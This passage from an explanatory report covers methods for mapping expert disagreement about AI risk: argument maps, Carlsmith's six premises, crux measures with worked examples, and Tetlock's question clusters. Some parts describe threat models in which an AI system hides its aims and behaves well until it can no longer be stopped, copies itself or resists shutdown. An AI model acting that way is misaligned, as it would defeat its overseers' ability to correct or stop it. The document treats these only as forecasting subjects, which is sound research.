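Two widely read works published in April 2025 came to stand for opposing views of AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, responded to the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The response disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risks by controlling systems without aligning them with human values. The essay's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discusses why a middle ground is hard to find.

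Yet in November 2025, writers from both sides published a list of eleven points on which they agreed, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The list grew out of a two-day workshop that July. Three of the participants had tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. Both sides thought that AI systems might soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but that the same systems might still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029. They also agreed that no one had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should be open about their safety measures.

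Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with *AI 2027* mostly about "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that the world would not be normal if such systems arrived and came into use within a decade. They are closer on P(U|C), the probability of a radical break with normal life if strong AGI arrives, than on P(C), the probability that it arrives. *AI 2027* treats its arrival as more likely than not. Kapoor and Narayanan think that building such systems would require feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

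Separate forecasts of the distant future would have hidden most of this agreement. The overlap means that events over the next few years may not show which camp is right, though Kapoor and colleagues said they were working on measures that might. Still, a handful of people negotiated the list, so it can't show what everyone who sympathises with either work believes. Some of the agreement also depends on cautious wording, such as the claim that benchmark saturation by 2027 or 2028 is "possible".

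### When labels harden

Later writers can make a camp look more definite than the original research did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes Field's two views as "polarized camps" of experts, one with a low probability of AI catastrophe and the other with a high one. Field didn't report such probabilities from his respondents or assign the respondents to camps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly simplifies the thirteen stances on consciousness, reporting that language models received higher probabilities under cognitively oriented stances and much lower ones under biologically oriented stances. But computational analogy, which looks for similarities to human information processing, was one of the two stances under which the evidence counted most strongly against the models. The evidence also counted against them under global workspace theory.

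Labels may affect the experts as well. A respondent told they belong to the "tool" camp may start defending positions they had never thought much about, or stop admitting doubts that sound like the other side's. According to Field, people in the online debate already call each other "doomer" and "accelerationist". It is plausible that publishing camps makes this worse, but none of the studies above tested it. Organisers can reduce the risk by naming camps after a specific claim instead of a type of person, and by asking respondents whether the description fits them.

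### What a report by camp should contain

A report should explain how the organisers chose the camps and whether they did so before or after seeing the forecasts. If they used the forecasts to choose the camps, the report should say that the gap between the camps' forecasts is partly a result of that method. It should also state how many people are in each camp, because readers will treat an average from seven people differently from an average from seventy.

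A report should give the spread within each camp alongside its average. Even the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and all three had pushed their dates back by two to four years since publishing the scenario. The report should also include respondents who fit neither camp, because leaving them out makes opinion look more divided than it is, and forcing them into the nearest camp makes the camps look larger than they are.

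Camp sizes should come with a warning that they don't measure credibility. Field's respondents included far more academics than safety researchers, largely because he emailed mostly conference authors. A different mailing list would have produced a different balance.

In an invented survey of sixty people about the ultimate question, a short report might look like this:

| Group, sorted by answers given before forecasting | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
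|---|---|---|---|
| Expect people to be able to turn AI systems off | 22 | 1% | 0.2% to 4% |
| Expect AI systems to resist being turned off | 15 | 15% | 5% to 30% |
| Fit neither description | 23 | 5% | 1% to 12% |

The largest group is in neither camp, and the two camps' ranges come within a percentage point of each other. Reporting only the 1% and the 15% would make the camps look much more separate than they are.

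## What does an argument map show that a set of forecasts does not?

An argument map sets out the reasoning behind a forecast, including replies to objections. The invented survey above gives a median forecast of 1% for people who expect to be able to turn AI systems off, but it doesn't show how that expectation leads to the forecast, or how those people would answer someone who expects AI systems to resist.

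The basic unit of an argument map is the claim, a statement that can be true or false. An argument takes some claims as premises and draws a conclusion from them. *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012) strictly defines how arguments are linked: one argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and attacks the other if its conclusion contradicts one of those premises. Every objection on the map is therefore an objection to a particular premise.

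The small argument map below covers the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Most of the material comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which discusses considerations on both sides.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1. Some advanced AI systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have. 2. People will not stop them in time. | AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. | Supports the claim |
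| B | 3. Early failures will be visible (disputed). 4. Governments and companies will respond strongly enough to the failures they see. | People will stop them in time. | Attacks premise 2 |
| C | 5. After nuclear accidents, countries such as the US cut back nuclear power. | Governments and companies will respond strongly enough. | Supports premise 4 |
| D | 6. A system with long-term goals does best by behaving well until people can no longer stop it. | Early failures will not be visible. | Attacks premise 3 |

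Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 2% and a worried expert puts it at 30%. Both accept premises 1, 4 and 5, but they disagree about premise 3. The forecasts show only that they are 28 points apart. The map shows that more examples of governments reacting to accidents would not move the worried expert, who already accepts premise 4. Evidence on whether tests can catch a system hiding its aims might move either of them.

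Argument D also has a gap, because its conclusion follows only if some systems are good enough at hiding their aims, and premise 6 doesn't establish that. Rewriting an argument until its conclusion follows exposes such hidden assumptions, and the sceptic may reject this one.

### Mapping the ethics of climate engineering

The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research commissioned Betz and Cacean's study as one of several reports on climate engineering. Climate engineering means large-scale intervention to offset climate change, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting more sunlight. The ministry's researchers wanted to know whether anyone should study these technologies, and whether anyone should use them. Betz and Cacean collected the literature and mapped its moral arguments. They presented drafts at a symposium and a workshop in autumn 2010, then revised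 the maps and finished the ministry's version in spring 2011.

The central argument for research rests mainly on three premises: that the technology should be ready for use at some future time, that the side-effects of research are negligible by comparison, and that there is no better way to have it ready in time. The map contains more than a hundred other numbered arguments. There are over a dozen technologies, and an argument that works for one may fail for another, so Betz and Cacean wrote "technology T" throughout and left the reader to fill it in. They used a second placeholder for the kind of research.

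Readers can find out what a position commits them to by choosing a technology and a kind of research, then marking the arguments and claims they accept. They must then accept whatever follows from those claims and reject every direct objection to their position. They can reject an argument by naming a single premise they consider false.

One worked example is the position that cloud brightening should be developed because it would be more efficient than cutting emissions. Cloud brightening would inject particles into the lower atmosphere to make ocean clouds reflect more sunlight. Someone who holds this position has to reject the claim that cutting emissions takes priority, along with all five arguments for that claim. They must also deny that using the technology would be morally wrong, and answer the objections about military use and international conflict. But they can stay neutral on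 whether cloud brightening might one day be the lesser of two evils.

In another example, someone thinks it would be wrong to fertilise the oceans to grow algae that absorb carbon dioxide, but wants research into it only to expose the risks. This person must reject the premise that the technology should be ready for use. They must also claim that a moratorium would not serve their purpose as well, and that research into the risks has negligible side-effects. A poll would count both people as supporters of research, although they disagree about nearly everything else.

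Betz and Cacean give conditional advice of the form "if you share these values and accept this forecast, then this objection fails", without saying which position is right. They defend this on democratic grounds, arguing that elected decision-makers should choose the values. This approach leaves a lot undecided, because a person can pass the consistency test while believing something absurd.

They also roughly separated arguments that rest on contested values, such as religious objections and appeals to fairness, from arguments that rest mostly on contested facts, such as the fear that research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They admit that this sorting was partly subjective. More evidence can help with the factual disputes but probably won't settle the disputes over values.

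### From a diagram to a model of AI risk

In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of disputed hypotheses about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Shah was a doctoral student, describes the diagram as showing how key hypotheses relate to each other. One hypothesis is about whether advanced AI will take the form of goal-directed agents. Cottier and Shah left out premises that most people in AI safety accepted, so the diagram shows disputes within that community better than disputes with outsiders.

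*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to extend the diagram and turn it into a quantitative model. The team built it in Analytica, a program for such models, and added sections on the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast such systems might improve, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, how safety research might help, and how people might lose control.

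In this model, unlike in the climate maps, an arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not anyone has argued from one to the other. These arrows make calculation possible, but they don't show who holds which reason. People also have to agree on the arrows. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* observes that experts on emerging technologies often disagree about the causal mechanisms themselves, in which case they need different diagrams, not just different numbers on the same diagram.

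The project completed the qualitative map and a first software version that could accept probabilities. The planned estimates from outside experts were harder to get. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that the team was still finding out whether experts meant the same things by their terms. The team gave participants cards with AI safety terms, asked them to group the cards, and discussed their reasons. It had so far tried its methods only internally, and it wondered whether the map might be worth more than any numbers.

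Some members of the project later built a narrower working model, based on a single argument by Carlsmith. Others have tried to automate the mapping. Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents a system that uses language models to extract probabilistic models from written arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) groups chains of reasoning from debates about AI by the causal mechanism they rely on, and finds 38 mechanisms on one side of the debate about existential risk and 32 on the other. It sums up the division as "emergence versus design", presumably meaning whether dangerous behaviour would arise by itself or only if someone built it in. This resembles Field's split between uncontrollable agents and controllable tools, though Field found his in survey answers.

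### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying his probabilities gives the probability that all six are true.

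| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
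| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but the notes he added to the report give only the new total. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 alone to 78% would produce 10%, so readers can't tell from the total whether he had lost confidence in engineers (premise 3) or in society's ability to recover from their mistakes (premise 5).

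Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the later MTAIR work, gives the reviewers' median as 9.15% and also shows how much they disagreed about each premise. The distribution fitted to their answers on premise 1, that the systems would be feasible by 2070, was almost even from 0% to 100%. On premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, most reviewers were close to 100%.

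Timing can't explain the most extreme differences, though. Moving premise 1 from 20% to 100% multiplies the result by five, but the highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Reviewers with the lowest estimates must have given very low probabilities to other premises too. The reviewers answered before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so their spread on premise 1 is probably more out of date than their spread on the other premises.

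The model also converts the reviewers' answers into a distribution of expert opinion, and the result looks wrong. On one of its charts, half of experts would put the risk below 1%, although the reviewers' median was 9.15%. This is probably because the model fits a separate curve to each of the six premises and draws from each curve independently. One very low draw makes the whole product tiny, and there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one of the six draws falls in the lowest tenth of its distribution. Real reviewers who give a low answer to one premise probably give low answers to others, so the low answers are concentrated among fewer people. In the climate example, averaging each input separately was misleading because it also ignored how the inputs were related.

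Some reviewers are missing from these results because they were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown. Participants in a workshop on the model had similar doubts. They found it odd that the model requires a stage with $1 trillion of damage, since a takeover by manipulation and economic pressure might not involve one. They also thought premise 3 mixed two questions: whether someone builds a dangerous system and whether anyone can build a safe one. If safe systems also exist, they might help stop the dangerous ones, which makes premises 4 and 5 hard to estimate.

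### Sorting views by how humanity survives

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from a shorter argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one premise fails, and the paper describes four ways this could happen. The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming so powerful, or if humanity bans the research. The second fails if powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that do.

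This sorts optimists in a way that a forecast can't. Two people who both put extinction at 1% may want opposite policies if one is counting on a ban and the other on technical barriers that would make a ban pointless. The four stories also allow a rough calculation, because humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail:

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄),

where each s is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones before it have failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance gets 6%. Someone who gives each story 10% gets 66%.

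Both this formula and Carlsmith's multiply a series of probabilities, which critics say tends to make the answer too low. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump roughly even odds of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination and so put his overall chance at about 2%, though Trump went on to win it.

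Multiplying the probabilities of a list of premises can go wrong in several ways. People may hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, and small errors then accumulate. If Carlsmith's first five probabilities were each ten points higher, his total would be 12%. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, a danger Carlsmith himself lists. Premise 5, for example, has to be judged as if AI systems had just caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, in a world very different from ours. The list also describes only one route to catastrophe. The workshop participants pointed out that AI might contribute to a catastrophe without any system seeking power, and that risk has to be added separately.

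Multiplying the probabilities is sound as long as each one assumes the earlier premises are true, so the remedy is to check the inputs. One way is to merge several premises into one, estimate its probability directly, and compare that with the product. For example, Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5 multiply to about 10%. A person who accepts premises 1 and 2 and then estimates a 30% chance of disempowerment has found an inconsistency worth investigating. Another option is to rewrite the argument as a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. But moderate probabilities on that list would make survival look unlikely, so the workshop participants advised against simply replacing one framing with the other.

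### Do maps help people reason?

The best evidence comes from teaching. Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018) studied a semester-long seminar at Princeton in which students practised drawing the structure of arguments from philosophy texts. The students improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions, by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Markers who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also rated their essays 0.87 standard deviations higher. If the marks followed a bell curve, the average seminar essay was better than about 80% of the comparison group's essays. These effects are large for one course, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and the students had weeks of practice with feedback, so some of the gain may come from good teaching or motivated students.

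A policymaker usually gets a finished map and an hour to read it. In an experiment closer to that situation, Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart (2010) gave psychology students an argument to study either as a map or as ordinary text. The results were less encouraging, because students who had the map remembered more of the argument but did not understand it better. Neither experiment tested whether maps help people judge a dispute among experts, so a case for publishing them has to rest partly on the arguments above.

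Maps can also become too large to read. Analytica's model of Carlsmith's six premises has roughly 150 objects, and the whole debate about AI risk is far larger. To keep their maps readable, Betz and Cacean started with an overview of the main claims, followed by a detailed map of each dispute. They used placeholders to avoid drawing a dozen similar maps. Most readers will probably use only the overview, which can show where the disputes are even if it can't show every reply.

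The mapper chooses what to include and has to interpret vague texts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises in a table and warns that they are closely related but not identical. For instance, it adds a separate precondition that some AI systems know whether they are in training or in use. In the *Preface* to his thesis, Meyer reports a small check on how far results depend on the mapper. Two people independently extracted models from two papers, one of them Carlsmith's, and the models had similar structures but different probabilities. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because Carlsmith numbered his premises and most papers don't.

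Betz and Cacean accept that there is no single correct reconstruction. They tried to state each argument in its strongest form and showed drafts to other scholars, and anyone can check whether a position is consistent with the map as drawn. Meyer reports in the *Discussion* chapter of his thesis that when his system failed to determine whether one claim supported another, the original text was often ambiguous. If so, these failures can help authors clarify what they meant.

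The remaining objection to argument maps is that they give a weak argument the same box and arrow as a strong one. A reader who counts arrows may side with whichever camp has published more, even though ten bad arguments support a claim no better than none. The organisers can reduce this problem by asking each expert to mark the premises they accept or to give each premise a probability, as Carlsmith's reviewers did. Readers can then see which arguments persuade experts. They still can't see which disputed premise matters most to the forecast, because two experts may disagree strongly about a premise that would barely change either expert's conclusion.

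## What is a crux, and how is its value measured?

Two people can argue for an hour about a claim that neither of their conclusions depends on. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills at workshops, developed a conversation technique called "double crux" to avoid this. Duncan Sabien explained the technique on the online forum LessWrong in *Double crux* (2017).

CFAR's main example is a dispute over claim A, that middle school students should wear uniforms. One person believes A and the other denies it, so they look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. The supporter of uniforms would give up A if B turned out to be false, and the opponent would accept A if B turned out to be true. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

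The two people first define their terms and choose a specific case. Each then lists their own cruxes, and they compare lists. When they find a shared one, they imagine each possible answer and check that it would change their minds. If B is too vague to settle, they look for a claim that B depends on, and continue until they reach something they can research or test. CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone has settled it, because the two people now agree on what their disagreement depends on.

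CFAR admitted that searching for cruxes was the weakest part of its method, and a handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is labeled "Preliminary/tentative". Dan, who worked at CFAR, expected the technique to be especially useful for disagreements such as whether it is better to work directly on a good cause or to earn money and donate it. People in such disputes already share most of their aims.

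Double crux suits beliefs that people either hold or drop. Forecasts of a distant catastrophe rarely work like that, since hardly any event in the next few years would take a careful person from 25% to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, therefore defined "crux" numerically in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). That definition, given earlier, is based on the expected change in a forecast of U, which makes being a crux a matter of degree.

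### Cruxes and red flags

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that people discussing AI risk sometimes used "crux" for any event that would change their minds a lot, however unlikely. They call such an event a red flag if it would raise the forecast and a green flag if it would lower it.

One of their red flags was a pair of growing disasters caused by AI before 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. The median sceptic in their 2023 exercise put U at about 0.1% and would have raised it to 1.3% if both disasters happened, but gave them only a 0.25% chance. Someone with exactly those forecasts would expect learning whether both disasters happened to move their estimate by 0.006 of a percentage point on average. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation was a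 red flag for Nordhaus in the same way.

A government can use the list of red flags to decide what to watch for, even if nobody expects to see them. The list of cruxes is more useful for deciding what to investigate, because a forecaster thinks there is a decent chance of learning something from the answers.

### Two worked examples

Rosenberg and colleagues give two sets of figures showing how strong a good crux was for a member of each camp. C is the event the crux question is about.

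| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 25% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U\|C) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U\|not C) | 29.7% | 0.41% |

Each set has to average back to the starting forecast. For the worried forecaster,

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%,

and for the sceptic,

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 0.674% + 0.328% = 1.002%,

which is 1% apart from rounding. If the average came out higher than the current forecast, the forecaster would be expecting to become more worried, and should be more worried already.

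One sceptic in the exercise had put U at 0.000001% and guessed there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. On a call, they realised this meant the forecast was probably too low, and decided to multiply it by ten.

The simplest measure of a crux is the expected absolute change in the forecast. The worried forecaster would fall by 18.8 points if C happened and rise by 4.7 points if it did not, so the expected change is

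0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points.

For the sceptic it is 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 points. The two terms in each sum are equal, apart from rounding, because expected rises and expected falls have to cancel.

The same rule limits how often someone with a very low forecast can expect a large shock. Suppose a person at 0.1% thinks there is a chance q of learning something that would take them to 1% or more. Those cases contribute at least q × 1% to their average future forecast, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. The average must equal 0.1%, so q can be at most 10%, and it can only be that high if the person drops to exactly zero whenever the shock doesn't come. They can't consistently say there is an even chance they will be at 1% by 2030.

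### Value of information

Absolute changes make every crux look weak for a sceptic, because a forecast of 1% has so little room to move. Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured changes by how much they would improve a forecaster's log score. This is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and a score closer to zero is better. If no catastrophe occurs, someone who gave it 25% scores log 0.75, or −0.125, while someone who gave it 6.2% scores log 0.938, or −0.028. (Logarithms to base 10 reproduce the published figures.)

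If the right probability is p, a forecaster who switches to it from q can expect to improve their log score by

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The value of information, VOI, is the improvement that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to the crux question:

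VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U)).

For the worried forecaster, the improvement is 0.0536 if C happens and 0.0025 if it does not. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a VOI of 0.0127. The sceptic's VOI is 0.0023.

These numbers mean little without a scale, so the institute's researchers compare them with the best possible question, which is U itself. Its answer would take the forecaster to 100% or to 0%. As McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, point out, the VOI of that perfect question equals the entropy of U, a standard measure of how uncertain someone is:

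maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U).

The maximum VOI is 0.244 at a forecast of 25%, 0.024 at 1% and 0.0034 at 0.1%. Percent of maximum (POM) is a question's VOI divided by that maximum. It measures the share of a forecaster's own uncertainty that they expect the question to remove. The worried forecaster's crux has a POM of 0.0127/0.244, or 5.2%, and the sceptic's has a POM of 0.0023/0.024, or 9.5%. The worried forecaster's crux therefore has the higher VOI but the lower POM.

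The choice between KL and POM can affect which change counts as larger. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The KL formula alone still ranks the second change higher, at 0.00146 compared with 0.00017 for the first. That makes it almost nine times as large, down from thirty times in percentage points. Dividing by the maximum reverses the order, giving 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second. The POM column is therefore more useful to a reader who shares the researchers' intuition.

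A crux that fully settled the question, as B is meant to do in a double crux, would score close to 100%. The two examples score far lower. Rosenberg and colleagues could not say whether 5% was good or bad, because they knew of no earlier project that had applied such measures to AI forecasting questions. POM can rank questions against one another, but nobody has established how high a score an organiser should hope for.

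A question's value can also depend heavily on whose probability is used. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate a second version of VOI that combines one camp's changes of mind with the other camp's probability for C. Suppose a sceptic says that an event would alarm them but gives it a 1% chance, while a worried forecaster gives it 25%. Using the worried forecaster's probability gives the sceptic's predicted change of mind twenty-five times as much weight as using the sceptic's own. The researchers suggest that the camps have an opportunity to bet when the two versions differ this much.

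### Convergent and divergent cruxes

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination, VOD, measures the effect on their disagreement. If their forecasts of U are a and b, the institute measures their disagreement as

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a).

The first term is what the second person would gain by adopting the first person's forecast, if the first person is right. The second term is the same with the roles reversed.

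The two people may give C different probabilities, so the calculation needs a compromise between them. The institute takes the geometric mean of their odds, the pooling rule that turned 0.12% and 20% into 1.7% earlier. If that gives C a probability of r, then

VOD = D now − [r × D if C happens + (1 − r) × D if it does not],

and the POM for a pair is VOD divided by D now. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, which means the pair should disagree less once they know the answer. A question with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, and the pair should disagree more.

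Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two invented people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| P(U) now | 60% | 1% |
| P(U) if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| P(U) if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement, D, is now 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it did not. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the compromise probability is 50%. The VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of D, which makes whether AGI arrives a strong convergent crux.

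Alice and Bob are now 59 percentage points apart. Someone who gave equal weight to their views on whether AGI will arrive would expect the gap to average about 30 points after the answer is known. Alice expects an average gap of less than one point, because she is almost sure that AGI will arrive and that Bob will then join her at 60%. Bob is almost sure that it won't arrive, so he expects the gap to stay at 59.

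### Why a shared probability can't narrow the gap

Now suppose that the worried forecaster and the sceptic in the earlier examples were answering the same question. They start 24 points apart. If C happened, the worried forecaster would fall to 6.2% and the sceptic would rise to 3.37%, leaving a gap of only 2.83 points. It looks like an excellent way to settle their dispute. If C did not happen, though, the gap would grow to 29.29 points, and both of them think this is the likelier result. The expected gap is

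0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24 points,

exactly where it began.

This follows from the averaging rule. Let p be the probability that both forecasters give C, and write a₁ and b₁ for their forecasts of U if C happens and a₀ and b₀ for their forecasts if it does not. Each person's forecasts average back to where they started, so the difference between them does too:

p × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p) × (a₀ − b₀) = a − b.

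The expected gap can't shrink. If the same person has the higher forecast after either answer, every difference in this sum has the same sign, and the expected gap stays the same. If the other person would have the higher forecast after one of the answers, a positive and a negative difference partly cancel in the sum. The expected gap grows in that case because it averages the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs.

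VOD is negative for the same pair. Their D is 0.364 now, and would be 0.008 if C happened and 0.589 if it did not. The expected value is 0.473, so VOD is −0.108 and the POM is about −30%. The question leaves the expected gap in points unchanged, but it is a strongly divergent crux on the institute's measure because the measure gives a lot of weight to ratios. The worried forecast is 25 times the sceptical one now and would be 72 times as high if C did not happen. More generally, VOD can never be positive for two people who give C the same probability and whose conditional forecasts average back to their current ones, because their expected D after the answer is at least as large as D now.

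To expect a narrower gap, the two people must disagree about C itself. Let p_A and p_B be their probabilities for C, with r between them, and suppose that A has the higher forecast of U after either answer. Then the expected gap falls by

(p_A − r) × (a₁ − a₀) + (r − p_B) × (b₁ − b₀).

Both terms are positive when C would alarm both people and the worried person thinks C is more likely. If the sceptic thought C was more likely, both terms would be negative and the gap would grow. CFAR's first condition for a double crux was that the two people disagree about B, and this arithmetic is a reason for that condition.

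A real pair from the 2023 exercise shows how small the effect can be. Blake, a sceptic, put U at 0.2%, and Yael, from the worried camp, put it at 22.9%. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yael gave 31.5%, and the compromise probability was 22.2%. Yael would raise her estimate of U to 30.5% if this happened and lower it to 19.4% if it did not, while Blake would barely change his. The formula gives an expected fall of about 1.0 percentage points in the gap between them, nearly all of it from Yael.

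Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap for this pair falls by 1.22 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.48. They seem to have applied the POM of 5.35% to the gap in percentage points, but POM measures disagreement by D, and a fall in D is not the same as a fall in percentage points. Weighting the gaps directly gives 21.7, which is only slightly different.

A divergent crux is still worth reporting, since it can show that two people would interpret the same news differently, for instance because only one of them trusts the researchers who produced it. But organisers who want to bring camps closer together should look first for events whose likelihood the camps disagree about.

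### Limits of conditional judgments

Every number above depends on people's guesses about how they would react to events that haven't happened. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), but did not ask for P(U|not C). They calculated it as

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)].

This makes the forecasts average back to the original forecast automatically, so the check in the worked examples can't detect inconsistency in a participant's real views. The inconsistency shows up only when the formula gives an impossible answer. For example, a sceptic at 1% who gave C a 20% chance and said they would go to 10% if C occurred would need a negative probability if it didn't.

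The calculation also magnifies small errors when C is likely. Suppose a forecaster puts P(U) at 25% and P(C) at 80%. If they answer 26% for P(U|C), the formula gives 21% for P(U|not C), but if they answer 27%, it gives 17%. Rounding one forecast by a point therefore changes the other by four points. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions. Asking for both conditional forecasts and showing participants any mismatch with their overall forecast would take longer but be safer.

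In these studies, the researchers calculate VOI and POM for each person and then report the group's median or mean. Putting a group's median forecasts into the formula will usually give a different answer, because the medians may come from different people. For the pair of growing disasters, the sceptics' median forecasts imply a POM of about 0.7%, but the median of their individual POMs was 0.01%.

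The values of single cruxes also can't be added up to get their combined value. If two laboratories tested the same systems, the second report might add almost nothing to the first. Other questions matter only in combination. Suppose U happens when exactly one of two independent events occurs, and each has a 50% chance. Learning about either event alone leaves the forecast at 50%, so each question has a VOI of zero, but the two answers together determine whether U happens. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would react to several surprises at once. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about combinations of four answers, but four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and each needs its own probability and its own forecast of U.

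A conditional forecast is not a causal claim either. Someone might think that strict US regulations would reduce the risk from AI, but still become more worried if they passed, because they think a government would pass them only if AI systems had become alarming. Most participants in the 2023 exercise seem to have reasoned this way, taking into account everything they would learn from the event. Their answers can identify signs of danger, but they don't show which policies would make people safer.

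Finally, two people may picture different events behind the same "yes". Asked whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine a system that holds out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the criteria. Because each gives a forecast for their own version, they may seem to disagree about what shutdown resistance implies when they actually disagree about which kind is likely. Detailed criteria help, but they set only the minimum for a "yes", and most of the cases a forecaster imagines may far exceed that minimum or barely meet it. Organisers can ask each forecaster to describe the most likely way for the answer to be "yes", and split the question if the descriptions differ.

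## How does a conditional tree show where forecasts part?

A policymaker may want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but nobody can score a forecast on that question because people would still disagree about the answer years later. A forecast of China's defence budget next year is easy to score but reveals little about China's intentions. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) called this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. His Good Judgment Project had won a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services.

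His solution was the question cluster, a set of questions that all have clear answers and each bear a little on the big question. A cluster on China might cover defence spending, clashes with Japan over disputed islands and attempts to block American warships. Forecasters would estimate how likely each event is if pessimists about China are right, and how likely it is if optimists are. Suppose someone gives a clash with Japan in the next year a 30% chance in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. A clash would then triple the odds that the pessimists are right, and a year without one would cut those odds by about a fifth.

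Tetlock also imagined two rival camps, such as economists for and against austerity, each writing ten or twenty questions that it expected to answer better than the other. A camp would win by answering its rival's questions better than the rival did. He doubted that famous pundits would take part, because their followers already expect them to win.

### From scenarios to measurable trends

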